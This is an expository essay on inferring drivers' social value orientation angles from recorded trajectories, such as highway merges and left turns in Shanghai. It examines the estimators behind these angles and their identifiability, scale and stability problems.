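A self-driving car would update its estimate of another driver's angle as new positions arrive. In one merge on Highway 101, the estimate for the driver in the target lane was near 0 degrees while that driver left no room. It rose when the driver dropped back to open a gap, and fell again when the driver closed up behind the merging vehicle. In a simulated merge where the researchers knew the true angle, the estimate settled near that angle only while the two cars were interacting.

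### The maximum-entropy alternative

Schwarting and colleagues describe a second way to weigh the candidates, based on the *maximum-entropy* model. In this model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its utility, so drivers usually choose good trajectories but sometimes choose worse ones. Of the models that reproduce the average behaviour in the data, it requires the fewest further assumptions about which trajectories drivers prefer.

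The Gaussian kernel measures mismatch by distance, so a recorded path one metre from the prediction counts against a candidate angle even if that metre would have mattered little to the driver. With maximum entropy, the mismatch counts only to the extent that the driver gave up utility by taking the recorded path.

Applied to the toy case, the maximum-entropy model turns the sharp threshold into a gradual one. The probability of yielding is

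1 / (1 + exp(3 × cos(φ) − 4 × sin(φ))).

The probability of yielding is 5 percent at 0 degrees, 50 percent at 36.9, 67 percent at 45 and 98 percent at 90. After a single yield, an angle of 20 degrees is unlikely but still possible. The best-fitting angle, however, is the highest one the analyst allows, because the probability of yielding keeps rising up to 90 degrees. An estimate from one yes-or-no decision can therefore look extreme because the data do not constrain it.

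*A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* gives a detailed version of this estimator. It uses only the most recent stretch of movement and adjusts the angle until the model's predicted values for the driver's two objectives match the recorded ones. A mathematical transformation keeps the angle strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, so the estimator can never identify a driver as competitive. The second objective is a penalty that both drivers share for getting too close to each other, whereas the 2019 method uses the other driver's reward.

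### The test on 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested their method on 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic on Highway 101. They compared the cars' actual positions with those predicted by four versions of the model. In the baseline, each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. The other three use the game, with different assumptions about the angle.

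| Model | Squared position error | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction (baseline) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Game, all drivers egoistic (0°) | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| Game, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Game, angle re-estimated over time | 0.753 | 0.87 |

The errors are relative to the baseline. The last column is the square root of the one before it and shows roughly how far off the predictions were in distance. The 25 percent improvement is in squared error and corresponds to about 13 percent in distance.

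Adding the egoistic game, in which drivers have no concern for others, reduced the squared error by only 5 percent. Most of the improvement came from letting the angle change, which reduced the squared error by 20 percent compared with the egoistic game, or the typical error in distance by about 11 percent.

This shows that the angle is useful for prediction, but it is weaker evidence that drivers differ in how much they care about each other. Unlike the egoistic model, the other two game models have a quantity that can be adjusted for each driver. A quantity for patience or reaction time might also have improved the predictions, but the study did not compare the angle with one. The changing angle has a further advantage because it can be adjusted to fit whatever the driver has just done, including things unrelated to other drivers, such as braking for a plastic bag.

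### Individual and group rewards

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, kept the game but changed what the angle weighs. Their *interaction preference value* (IPV) is an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, and a driver in their model maximises

cos(IPV) × individual reward + sin(IPV) × group reward.

The individual reward depends only on the driver's own movement, increasing with the distance covered along the intended path and decreasing when the car strays from it. The group reward increases with the square of the distance between the two cars when they are closest, and also depends on when that moment comes. Zhao and colleagues describe the timing factor as a reward for delaying the conflict, but the formula as printed gives a higher reward when the closest moment comes earlier.

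Progress is measured in metres and separation in squared metres, so without an adjustment the reward with the larger numbers would dominate. Zhao and colleagues therefore convert both rewards to z-scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. At an IPV of 45 degrees, one standard deviation of individual reward counts as much as one standard deviation of group reward. Equal weight therefore depends on how much each reward usually varies, whereas in the Slider Measure it means that one unit of money for oneself counts as much as one unit for the other person.

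To estimate an oncoming driver's IPV, the method draws candidate angles evenly from the whole range and creates a virtual oncoming car for each. It then simulates how each virtual car would interact with the turning car, again using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to solve the game. Angles get more weight when their virtual car's path is more similar to the real car's path, and the estimate is the weighted average of the angles, like the 51 degrees in the example above.

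The calculation needs only the two cars' observed trajectories, so a third party can do it, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Scoring a deployed vehicle from the roadside would require this. The calculation was slow, and ran in real time only when the drivers planned no more than five steps ahead. Speed matters less for scoring a vehicle than for driving one, because an observer can analyse recordings later.

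### Why Zhao and colleagues rejected self and other

Zhao and colleagues abandoned the original split between reward to self and reward to other because some outcomes, such as avoiding a collision, benefit both drivers. An analyst using the split must either count such an outcome twice or assign it arbitrarily to one side. The researchers wanted a measure that would work the same way across different traffic situations.

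If safety counts for both drivers, it appears in both rewards, and its total weight is cos(φ) + sin(φ). This is 1 at 0 degrees, about 1.41 at 45 degrees and 1 again at 90 degrees. A driver who becomes more considerate would therefore care more about avoiding a crash up to 45 degrees and less beyond it, which is a poor description of altruism. Placing safety in a separate group reward avoids this.

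At an IPV of 0 degrees, a driver gives no weight to keeping away from the other car. An ordinary selfish person still wants to avoid a crash, so the IPV cannot represent someone who is careful purely out of self-interest. Zhao and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately and impose no hard rule against collisions, partly so that the model can explain crashes and drivers who leave safety to the other person. Schwarting and colleagues, in contrast, keep safety limits in the calculation at every angle.

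The other drawback is that the group reward has no term for the other driver's lost time. In the toy case, the waiting driver gained 4 units, presumably by getting across sooner. The IPV would reflect this generosity only if it also increased the distance between the cars. The IPV is therefore closer to measuring how much a driver does to keep the cars apart than how much they would give up for the other person. For the same reason, an IPV of 30 degrees doesn't mean the same thing as a fitted angle of 30 degrees under the 2019 method.

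### Left turns in Shanghai

Zhao and colleagues tested the method at the intersection of Jianhe and Xianxia roads in Shanghai, where left-turning cars often have to cross oncoming traffic. They filmed the intersection from a nearby building between 4:00 and 5:40 in the afternoon and extracted 210 left-turn trajectories and 801 straight ones. They kept the cases where pedestrians and cyclists did not affect the turning car, and paired that car at each moment with the first oncoming car approaching the crossing point, which gave 613 pairs. With at most 210 turning cars, each appears in about three pairs on average, so the sample contains fewer independent drivers than there are pairs.

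The researchers predicted both cars' movements 1.2 seconds ahead, using the same game with and without IPV estimation. Estimating the IPV reduced the average position error over that period by 9.0 percent and the final position error by 14.5 percent. The 9.0 percent reduction is close to the 11 percent improvement in distance from using a changing angle instead of the egoistic game on Highway 101, although the roads, manoeuvres and baselines differ.

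The result has a similar limitation to the earlier study. Zhao and colleagues calibrated the rest of the model on the same Shanghai recordings, so the test does not show how well the method would work at a new intersection. When they repeated the estimate for one turn with different reward terms, the general trend stayed the same but the values changed.

That turn also shows how the labels can mislead. The oncoming car would have reached the crossing point first, but its driver kept slowing down, so the driver waiting to turn accelerated and went first. The method classified the oncoming driver as cooperative and the turning driver as competitive, even though the turning driver was responding to the other driver's yielding. If the turning driver had hesitated, the method might have scored that driver as more cooperative while both cars stood still.

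### What newer estimators have changed

Later researchers still infer preferences from movement, but have changed nearly every step. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) replaces the single best angle with a probability distribution. The method starts with a broad assumption about a driver's angle and uses the maximum-entropy model to update it with each new stretch of movement. It also learns which moments in the last three seconds are most informative. A neural network then uses the angle and the self-driving car's plan to predict the next five seconds of movement.

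To check whether the angle helped, they also gave the network the same fixed angle for every driver. The table shows the average position error in NGSIM and in highD, a collection of drone recordings from German highways.

| Angle given to the network | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for everyone | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| 45° for everyone | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| 90° for everyone | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
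| Estimated and updated for each driver | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

The updated angle reduced the error by 10 percent in NGSIM and 14 percent in highD, compared with assigning every driver 45 degrees. But the network can use the angle in any way that improves its forecasts, so better predictions no longer show that drivers weigh two rewards according to the formula. One published example raises the same doubt. A car travelled at a steady 7 metres per second while a much faster car prepared to merge ahead of it. The slower car's estimated angle rose to about 135 degrees, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as strong altruism. The cosine of 135 degrees is negative, so according to the formula this driver was trying to make their own situation worse.

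*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) addresses two weaknesses of an angle that changes from moment to moment. First, a single manoeuvre can change the whole assessment, so the paper estimates a slowly changing state of the human driver separately from the driver's short-term strategy. Second, ordinary driving at a distance can distort the estimate, so the paper uses the gap between the cars and their closing speed as direct evidence only when the robot car is ahead and the cars are close enough to negotiate who goes first. Both changes would also be useful for a score.

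*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) relaxes the assumption that drivers always find the best response. It uses a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each driver tends to choose better actions but makes mistakes, and expects the other driver to do the same. Song applied it to drivers on German highways who were about to cut into a narrow gap. Up to 51 percent of the cut-ins that the learned models predicted happened, compared with 4.4 percent for an earlier game model whose utilities came from physical formulas. Song's models learn how drivers weigh features of the surrounding traffic, but they do not produce an angle.

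*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) studies simple decisions like the one in the toy case, where two players each choose to go or wait. One of its estimators assumes noisy best responses. Others assume a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players follow a common signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and neither would gain by ignoring it. The choice of assumption affects how to interpret waiting, since a driver who waits because of a shared convention may not be sacrificing anything for the other person.

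Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, went in the opposite direction and removed the game altogether. They calculate the angle directly from how far each car moves between two video frames:

angle = arctan(distance moved by the other car / distance moved by the driver's own car).

The angle is easy to calculate, but it measures relative speed. Two cars travelling equally fast each score 45 degrees. A car at 10 metres per second next to one at 15 scores 56 degrees, and a stationary car next to a moving one scores 90, even if it has broken down. In 36 lane-change conflicts on Highway 101, Wang and colleagues found higher angles among drivers who yielded than among those who passed. However, they had used the angles as one of two criteria to label drivers as yielding, so the labelling itself produced some of the difference.

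Other researchers have given up the single angle. *SocialDriveGen* argues that one angle cannot distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones, and uses two separate dimensions instead. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates ten quantities for each vehicle, including its preferred speed, how strongly it avoids conflicts and how long its driver takes to react to other cars. The median reaction delay was 1.31 seconds. If a model leaves out this delay, slow reactions could look like a lack of consideration.

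Khakpour and colleagues also compared three assumptions about how drivers take each other into account, using 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. In the self-interested version (0 degrees), drivers anticipate each other but minimise only their own costs. In the cooperative version (45 degrees), all drivers minimise their total cost. In the independent version, drivers respond to a fixed forecast of the other cars and assume that nobody will react to them.

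All three versions reproduced the recorded trajectories almost equally well, with average errors of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.03 metres. Differences appeared only when the models predicted the paths of vehicles not used for calibration, given just each vehicle's starting state and route. The self-interested version had an average error of 7.45 metres, compared with 7.77 for the cooperative version and 7.78 for the independent one. Its advantage was larger when another vehicle was nearby. In a smaller test where the models were also given each vehicle's final position, the differences were not significant.

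This shows that a good fit to recorded trajectories is poor evidence for any particular angle, since modelled drivers at 0 and at 45 degrees could both reproduce the recordings to within about a metre. Even the self-interested drivers slowed down for other cars, because avoiding near-collisions was part of their own objective. These findings do not contradict the result from the 92 merges, because Khakpour and colleagues gave all drivers the same degree of concern for others and did not estimate individual angles.

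## When can the fitted angle be trusted?

Researchers can test an estimator by simulating drivers with a known angle and checking whether the estimator recovers it. Both the 2019 method and the IPV pass this test while the cars are interacting. But the simulated drivers follow the same model that the analyst fits to them. Real drivers may slow down for reasons the model leaves out, and those reasons can bias the fitted angle.

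### Recovering a known angle

In the simulated merge by Schwarting and colleagues, a self-driving car estimated the angle of a driver in the next lane. The true angle was 80 degrees, close to pure altruism. The estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain at first, when the cars hardly affected each other. It quickly settled near 80 degrees when the self-driving car approached the end of its lane and the cars' movements had to determine which went first. After the merge, the estimate drifted away from 80 degrees and became more uncertain again.

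Zhao and colleagues simulated a left turn in which the turning car had an IPV of −45 degrees and the oncoming car had an IPV of 45 degrees. The estimates for both cars started at 0, soon reached the true values and then fluctuated slightly around them. They faded once one car had passed the crossing point.

The angle can be estimated only when cars interact, because a driver on an empty road behaves the same way at any angle. Without an interaction, every candidate angle predicts nearly the same path and gets nearly the same weight, so the weighted average falls in the middle of the candidate range. The IPV runs from −90 to 90 degrees, so its average would be 0 and the driver would look selfish. If the candidates ran from 0 to 90 degrees instead, the same recording would give 45, and the driver would look prosocial. A score should therefore be based only on the stretches where the cars affected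 each other, and should be reported with its uncertainty.

Tests on simulated drivers can reveal programming errors and show how much interaction an estimator needs, but they can't show that people weigh rewards the way the model assumes, because the simulated drivers are programmed to weigh them that way. A harder test would generate the data with one model and fit a different model to it.

### The scale of the rewards

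The angle compares two rewards, so it depends on the units of each. Suppose an analyst overstates a driver's own reward by a factor *k*. The analyst's model then maximises

cos(fitted angle) × *k* × reward to self + sin(fitted angle) × reward to other.

This model makes the same choices as the real driver if the ratio between the two weights is the same:

sin(fitted angle) / (*k* × cos(fitted angle)) = sin(true angle) / cos(true angle).

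It follows that

tan(fitted angle) = *k* × tan(true angle).

| True angle | Fitted angle if *k* = 0.5 | Fitted angle if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | −26.6° | −63.4° |
| 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 20° | 10.3° | 36.1° |
| 45° | 26.6° | 63.4° |
| 80° | 70.6° | 85.0° |

A driver who gives both rewards equal weight could score 63.4 degrees if the analyst doubles the driver's own reward, or 26.6 degrees if the analyst halves it. Both would fit the recorded trajectory equally well, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the data.

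The sign of the angle never changes, and if *k* is the same for everyone, the order of the drivers doesn't change either. An analyst could then still tell which of two driving policies gives others more weight, even without knowing either angle.

But *k* can differ between drivers. Someone rushing to a hospital may value each second twice as much as the analyst assumes, which makes *k* 0.5, so a true angle of 45 degrees is fitted as 26.6. Someone on a leisurely drive may value each second half as much as the analyst assumes, which makes *k* 2, so a true angle of 30 degrees is fitted as 49.1. The analyst would then rank the two drivers in the wrong order.

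The Slider Measure avoids the problem by paying both people in the same currency. In traffic, analysts have to choose a scale. *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* weights its terms "to avoid one dominating the other". This is sensible for the calculation, but the weights also determine *k*.

Zhao and colleagues standardise both rewards, so their scale depends on the sample. Suppose individual reward varies twice as much at a second intersection, while group reward varies as before. If the analyst recalculates the z-scores there, each unit of individual reward changes the z-score by half as much. A driver who scored 45 degrees at the first intersection would then score 26.6 degrees at the second, despite making the same trade-offs at both.

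### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

The scale problem is a special case of what Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. Their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal because all behaviours earn the same reward.

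Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The angle, however, weighs the reward to self against another driver's reward. An analyst who learns the reward to self from people driving alone can determine it only up to an unknown factor. That factor doesn't matter on an empty road, but it becomes *k* when the analyst adds a second driver's reward.

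Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with a deeper ambiguity. An observer sees only behaviour, which results from both a reward and a planner, meaning whatever turns the reward into actions. A driver who brakes for a waiting car may be generous and good at planning, or may have no preferences and brake out of fixed habit. In principle, the driver could even be spiteful and always choose the action that least serves that spite.

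Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out such alternatives, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help either. The analyst has to add assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be derived from observation alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less damaging than it sounds, because traffic engineers don't seriously consider that a driver who seems cooperative might be spiteful but incompetent. They already make the kind of assumption the result calls for, usually by treating drivers as nearly optimal planners. The fitted angle is only as reliable as that assumption, and more recordings of the same kind won't test the assumption.

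Games add further ambiguity. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2025) works out which costs would produce a given equilibrium in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In its three-player example, each player has 13 unknown cost parameters at each moment but only 4 equations to determine them, so the algorithm finds just one of many sets of costs that would reproduce the players' behaviour. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in games without a fixed end. According to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), complete rewards generally can't be recovered even from infinite data.

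The angle may still be identifiable. It is a single number, so a few encounters with different stakes can narrow it down if the analyst has the right reward functions and the right model of the drivers. Fixing the reward functions in advance doesn't remove the ambiguity, though, because the fitted angle then depends on whether the analyst's assumptions are correct.

### When the data contain too little conflict

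Even one number can be impossible to estimate if the recordings lack the right encounters. Khakpour and colleagues tested this for the weight their simulated drivers give to avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic. The weight is part of each driver's own cost function, but it resembles the group reward in the IPV because it favours keeping the cars apart. The researchers tried nine values between 10 and 1,000 for each vehicle, kept everything else fixed and checked whether the fit got worse.

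The weight could not be identified for 71 percent of the 55 vehicles with a crossing partner, because changing it hardly changed the fit. The conflict term has much effect only when the model predicts that two cars will come within about 3 metres of each other, but the typical predicted separation was 9 to 13 metres.

The same weight had a large effect in 93 simulated encounters with much tighter timing. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share ending in a collision from 43 to 12 percent. Braking also became gentler because the cars adjusted earlier. Ordinary traffic recordings can therefore contain almost no information about a quantity that strongly affects close encounters.

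One partial remedy is to report a range of plausible values. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of reporting only the best-fitting value. When a car has just entered an intersection, a method that does this may confidently predict that the car will go straight, although it could still turn left. Their method returns a probability distribution. For an angle, a distribution would show when the recording fits several values about equally well. It would not show that the assumed rewards were wrong, because every candidate angle relies on the same rewards.

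*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the purpose. Forecasts can tolerate more ambiguity than scores can. In the robot experiments in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026), the recovered costs still worked when the dynamics changed slightly, which is some evidence that forecasts can hold under new conditions.

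### What else can look like concern for others

In the earlier example, the oncoming driver loses 3 units by slowing down and the waiting driver gains 4. If there is also a 0.5 percent chance that the waiting car pulls out and causes a crash, in which the oncoming driver would lose 400 units, the expected loss from carrying on is 2 units. Slowing down removes this risk, but the driver loses 3 units by doing so, so a completely selfish driver still carries on.

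The table shows how little has to change before the selfish driver slows down instead.

| What changes | New value | The selfish driver's reason for slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of crashes | A crash feels like a loss of 800, not 400 | Avoids an expected loss of 4 at a cost of 3 |
| Uncertain sensors | The estimated risk is 1%, not 0.5% | Avoids an expected loss of 4 at a cost of 3 |
| Legal duty to yield | Carrying on adds an expected penalty of 2 | Avoids an expected loss of 4 at a cost of 3 |
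| Short planning horizon | Only 1 of the 3 units of cost falls within the horizon | Avoids an expected loss of 2 at an apparent cost of 1 |
| Wrong belief | The driver thinks the other car is about to go and puts the risk at 1% | Avoids an expected loss of 4 at a cost of 3 |

In every row, the driver gives the other person's reward no weight. An analyst who ignored the risk would still conclude that the angle was above 36.9 degrees. One who included the original risk but missed the change would put it above 14.0 degrees, because slowing down would seem to reduce the driver's own reward by only 1 unit overall.

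**Caution and sensors.** A self-driving vehicle that brakes more readily when it can't see well would score higher in fog than in sunshine, although its objective is the same. Its caution may not even be considerate, because early braking may help the car in front but endanger the one behind. A model of two cars leaves out the danger to the car behind. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of crashes involving self-driving vehicles in California, in which human drivers rear-ended the self-driving vehicle in 57 percent of cases, often after it behaved unexpectedly.

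In the Shanghai recordings, when the turning driver waited, the average IPV was about 11 degrees for the turning driver and 1 degree for the oncoming driver, who had the right of way. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as drivers following the custom that whoever has lower priority cooperates. That is plausible, but a driver who waits only to avoid a fine or a crash would look the same in the data. The 10-degree difference may therefore reflect which driver had the right of way more than the drivers' attitudes.

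**Planning horizon.** A short horizon can also lead the analyst to underestimate a planner's concern for others. If the waiting driver would gain only after the horizon ends, even a planner that gives full weight to other drivers' gains will leave this one out of its calculation and carry on.

**Beliefs.** *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes two cars in neighbouring lanes, one of which wants to move into the other's lane. Each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants, so both drive overcautiously and block each other. An observer who assumes the drivers know each other's objectives would conclude that both want to stay in their lanes. Khan and colleagues suggest the observer could be a city regulator, and a regulator scoring self-driving vehicles could make the same mistake.

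Khan and colleagues also ran a harder test, generating data with one model and fitting another to it. The standard method's errors grew considerably when the simulated agents held different beliefs about each other. Their own method estimates both what each agent wants and what it thinks the others want. This helped in their simulations, but the method has more quantities to estimate and can settle on an explanation that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

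**Consistency.** The fitted angle can also be wrong if the analyst misjudges how reliably a driver chooses the better option. In the maximum-entropy version of the original example, without the crash risk, a driver at 45 degrees yields 67 percent of the time. If the driver's choices respond twice as strongly to differences in reward, this rises to 80 percent. An analyst who assumes the usual level of consistency would then fit an angle of 53 degrees, mistaking the driver's greater consistency for generosity.

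This kind of error could also make the angle appear to change during an encounter. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) finds that how rationally drivers behave depends on their distance from the point where their paths cross. Estimated rationality rose as one car approached that point, but peaked 12 metres before it for the other car. If a model assumes constant rationality, such changes might be mistaken for changes in the driver's concern for others.

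### A planner that treats other cars as obstacles

The baseline planner in the test on 92 merges treats other cars as moving obstacles and gives their rewards no weight, so its true angle is 0 degrees. The fitted angle could be quite different and would depend on the situation.

Suppose this planner meets another car where the road narrows to one lane. It predicts that the other car will keep going, so it gives way. If the analyst assumes that the other car would have braked, giving way looks like a sacrifice, because a selfish driver who expected the other car to brake would have gone first. With the same stakes as before, a loss of 3 for the planner and a gain of 4 for the other car, the fitted angle would be above 36.9 degrees.

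At the left turn, the same planner predicts that the stationary car will not move, so it carries on and scores below 36.9 degrees. An analyst who had recorded only narrow roads would call the planner considerate, although it might seem selfish from left turns alone.

This planner could also get a positive score under the IPV just for keeping its distance, because greater separation increases the group reward. A planner with a wide safety margin would leave the same space around a runaway trailer, which has no interests to consider.

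Recordings may not show whether a planner anticipates other drivers' reactions or simply avoids their vehicles as obstacles, since the independent version of the model by Khakpour and colleagues fitted the recordings almost as well as the self-interested game. The game's predictions of new trajectories were more accurate by 0.47 metres for vehicles with another vehicle nearby, but by only 0.07 metres for the rest. This suggests that human drivers anticipate each other's reactions, but it doesn't show whether a particular company's software does the same.

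### Changing the reward terms

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of reward terms is "empirical and somewhat subjective". To see how much this choice matters, they re-estimated the IPV in one Shanghai turn with two other reward functions. One replaced the reward for distance covered with a penalty for deviating from the speed limit. The other added a penalty for jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. They recalibrated both versions on the same recordings.

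Both versions gave the same general trend, though the precision varied. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the estimates depend mainly on the observed trajectories rather than the reward function.

The result is encouraging for comparisons over time within one encounter. It offers little support for the exact number of degrees, because the scale formula would give roughly the same result even if the scale were wrong. A wrong scale changes the size of an angle but not its sign.

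The test was also limited to a single turn, and both changes affected only the individual reward. Caution could be scored as cooperation in any version built on the same group reward, so agreement between the three versions doesn't rule out that error. A stronger test would change the group reward across many encounters and check whether the drivers stayed in the same order.

### Why better predictions are not enough

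Zhao and colleagues also argue that a reward function that better captures drivers' real motives will produce more human-like trajectories, and so more reliable estimates. This is reasonable, but a model can predict trajectories well even if its angle measures something other than SVO.

The earlier example, in which drivers choose how much to slow down, shows why. Slowing by *s* metres per second lowers the driver's own payoff by *s*² units and raises the other driver's by 4*s*. If a driver slows by exactly 1 metre per second, at least three models predict that choice.

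| Model of the driver | Angle | Own cost of slowing | Own safety gain | Predicted slowing | If the other driver gains twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly considerate | 26.6° | *s*² | none | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Fully prosocial but dislikes braking | 45° | 2*s*² | none | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Selfish but nervous | 0° | *s*² | 2*s* | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

A researcher could instead give every driver an angle of 45 degrees and estimate how much each one dislikes braking. For drivers between 0 and 90 degrees, this would predict the slowing exactly as well as estimating the angle. The lower prediction errors on Highway 101 and in Shanghai therefore support both explanations equally.

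An analyst can distinguish some of the explanations by comparing different encounters. If the waiting driver has twice as much to gain, the considerate driver slows down more but the nervous driver doesn't. The driver who dislikes braking still behaves exactly like the mildly considerate one. To tell those two apart, the analyst would have to watch them drive alone, for example to see how gently they brake for a red light. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* likewise recommends observing agents in different environments.

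Solo driving can supply the missing comparison only if the analyst also chooses a common unit. It may show that one driver would rather lose two seconds than brake hard, but the analyst still has to decide that a second lost by this driver counts the same as a second lost by the other.

### Merged motives and hidden goals

To tell selfish drivers from reckless ones, *SocialDriveGen* proposes a model with two quantities. It separates a driver's task, such as completing a lane change, from everyday concerns such as safety, comfort and staying in lane. The driver maximises

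*λ* × (cos(φ) × own everyday reward + sin(φ) × other's everyday reward) + own task reward.

The angle *φ* divides the driver's concern between the two people, while *λ* determines how much either person's safety and comfort matter compared with getting the task done, so a reckless driver has a low *λ*.

A single angle can hide differences between drivers, as two invented examples show. A selfish driver with a *λ* of 1 and a φ of 12 degrees gives their own safety a weight of 0.98 and the other person's a weight of 0.21. A reckless driver with a *λ* of 0.3 and a φ of 45 degrees gives both a weight of 0.21. If an analyst compares only the driver's progress with the other person's safety, both drivers score about 12 degrees, but the selfish driver will avoid a crash for their own sake and the reckless driver may not. Knowing *λ* would help to distinguish them, although *SocialDriveGen* uses it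 to generate traffic and doesn't test whether it can be estimated from recordings.

The paper's objection that drivers usually can't see each other's goals also matters for scoring. If an analyst knows from the rest of the recording that a car changed lanes, and includes this in the reward to other, a driver who didn't make room because they didn't know the lane change was coming will look selfish.

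A driver's goal is sometimes visible, however. Jain and colleagues add camera images to their estimates because turn signals and vehicle type can reveal what a driver intends. At a left turn, the waiting car's position and indicator usually make its goal clear to approaching drivers, so an analyst has better grounds for including the waiting driver's lost time there than when a car changes lanes without signalling.

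## Does the fitted angle behave like a stable trait?

A trait is a lasting difference between individuals. The slider angle comes fairly close, since people's ranks still correlate at 0.58 after four years. A single driver's fitted angle, however, can change from selfish to prosocial and back during one merge. It also depends on whether the driver is merging or making room.

### Years and seconds

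In the Highway 101 merge that Schwarting and colleagues analysed, the angle of the driver in the target lane changed from egoistic to more prosocial in about three seconds, then became egoistic again after the merge. By comparison, the average person's score on the Slider Measure in the Dutch panel changed by about 5 degrees from one month to the next.

Zhou and colleagues give a more extreme example. The slower car's angle started near 0, rose to about 135 degrees, and fell to about 22.5 degrees later in the same merge. The starting value doesn't reflect the driver's behavior, because the algorithm initially treats everyone as selfish to avoid risky decisions. But the later fall of more than 110 degrees came from the driver's movements.

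In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, the angle changes faster still. Pairs of participants used a keyboard to control the speeds of a pedestrian and a vehicle whose paths crossed. Games lasted 6.2 seconds on average, and the researchers calculated both players' angles at every moment. They treat the two angles adding up to 90 degrees as a sign that the players' values complement each other. In the smoothest games, the sum quickly settled at 90. In others, it dipped while both players accelerated, then recovered when one gave way. In others, it went up and down without settling.

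The formula explains much of this movement. Each player's angle is the arctangent of reward to other divided by reward to self. The reward to self grows with the distance the player has covered, and the reward to other grows with the distance the other player has covered. The reward to self also includes the player's current speed relative to the human average. Two angles sum to 90 degrees when their tangents multiply to 1. If each player's speed is scaled the same way in both players' rewards, the distances cancel in that product, and the angles sum to 90 degrees exactly when one player is as far above the average speed as the other is below it. This reasonably describes one player going while the other waits, but it would be true whatever the players cared about.

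Some of the changes in fitted angles may also come from the estimator. In the simulated merge, the estimate drifted once the cars stopped interacting, although the driver's true angle stayed the same. The return to egoism on Highway 101 came after the other car had merged, when there was little interaction left. The earlier change, when the driver dropped back to open a gap, is harder to attribute to the estimator.

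The comparison with the slider angle is also somewhat unfair, because the Slider Measure presents the same choices every time, while a driver's situation changes every second. A fitted angle from one encounter is more like a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which Frei and colleagues found to be much less stable than the slider angle.

### The effect of role

Schwarting and colleagues also compared the average angles of merging drivers with those of the drivers around them. Merging drivers were more likely to have competitive angles, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.002). It is also unlikely to reflect personality, because the two groups probably contain similar people. Nearly everyone who uses a highway sometimes merges onto it and sometimes makes room for others.

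A merging driver's lane is about to end, however, so waiting may be worse for them than for a driver already on the highway. If the reward function doesn't penalize their waiting enough, the analyst will fit too low an angle to a considerate merging driver, as with the driver rushing to a hospital.

The left turns in Shanghai show a similar dependence on role. Zhao and colleagues averaged each driver's IPV over the encounter and grouped the encounters by which car went first. They split the encounters where the turning car went first by whether its average IPV was positive or negative. The table converts their figures from radians to degrees. The turning car's head start is how much sooner than the other car it would have reached the crossing point if both had kept their initial speeds.

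| Outcome | Turning driver's mean IPV | Oncoming driver's mean IPV | Turning car's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning car goes first, positive IPV | 15.5° | 3.4° | 2.8 s |
| Turning car goes first, negative IPV | −19.5° | −1.7° | 3.5 s |
| Turning car waits | 10.9° | 1.1° | −5.6 s |

Oncoming drivers, who had the right of way, averaged close to 0 degrees in all three groups, while turning drivers varied much more. The 35-degree difference between the first two rows arises partly because Zhao and colleagues used the sign of the IPV to form those groups. The difference in head start is more informative because it existed before the drivers had negotiated anything. Turning drivers seem to have driven competitively mainly when they had more time to spare, though the evidence for this is modest (P = 0.07).

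The IPV can also change with the stage of the manoeuvre. In the turn that Zhao and colleagues examined in detail, the turning driver had a competitive IPV while taking the gap and a cooperative one once the gap was safe. They conclude that an individual driver's preference varies during an interaction, while drivers as a group show stable averages for a given task. Those averages describe the task of turning left across traffic, but a trait would have to distinguish one left-turning driver from another.

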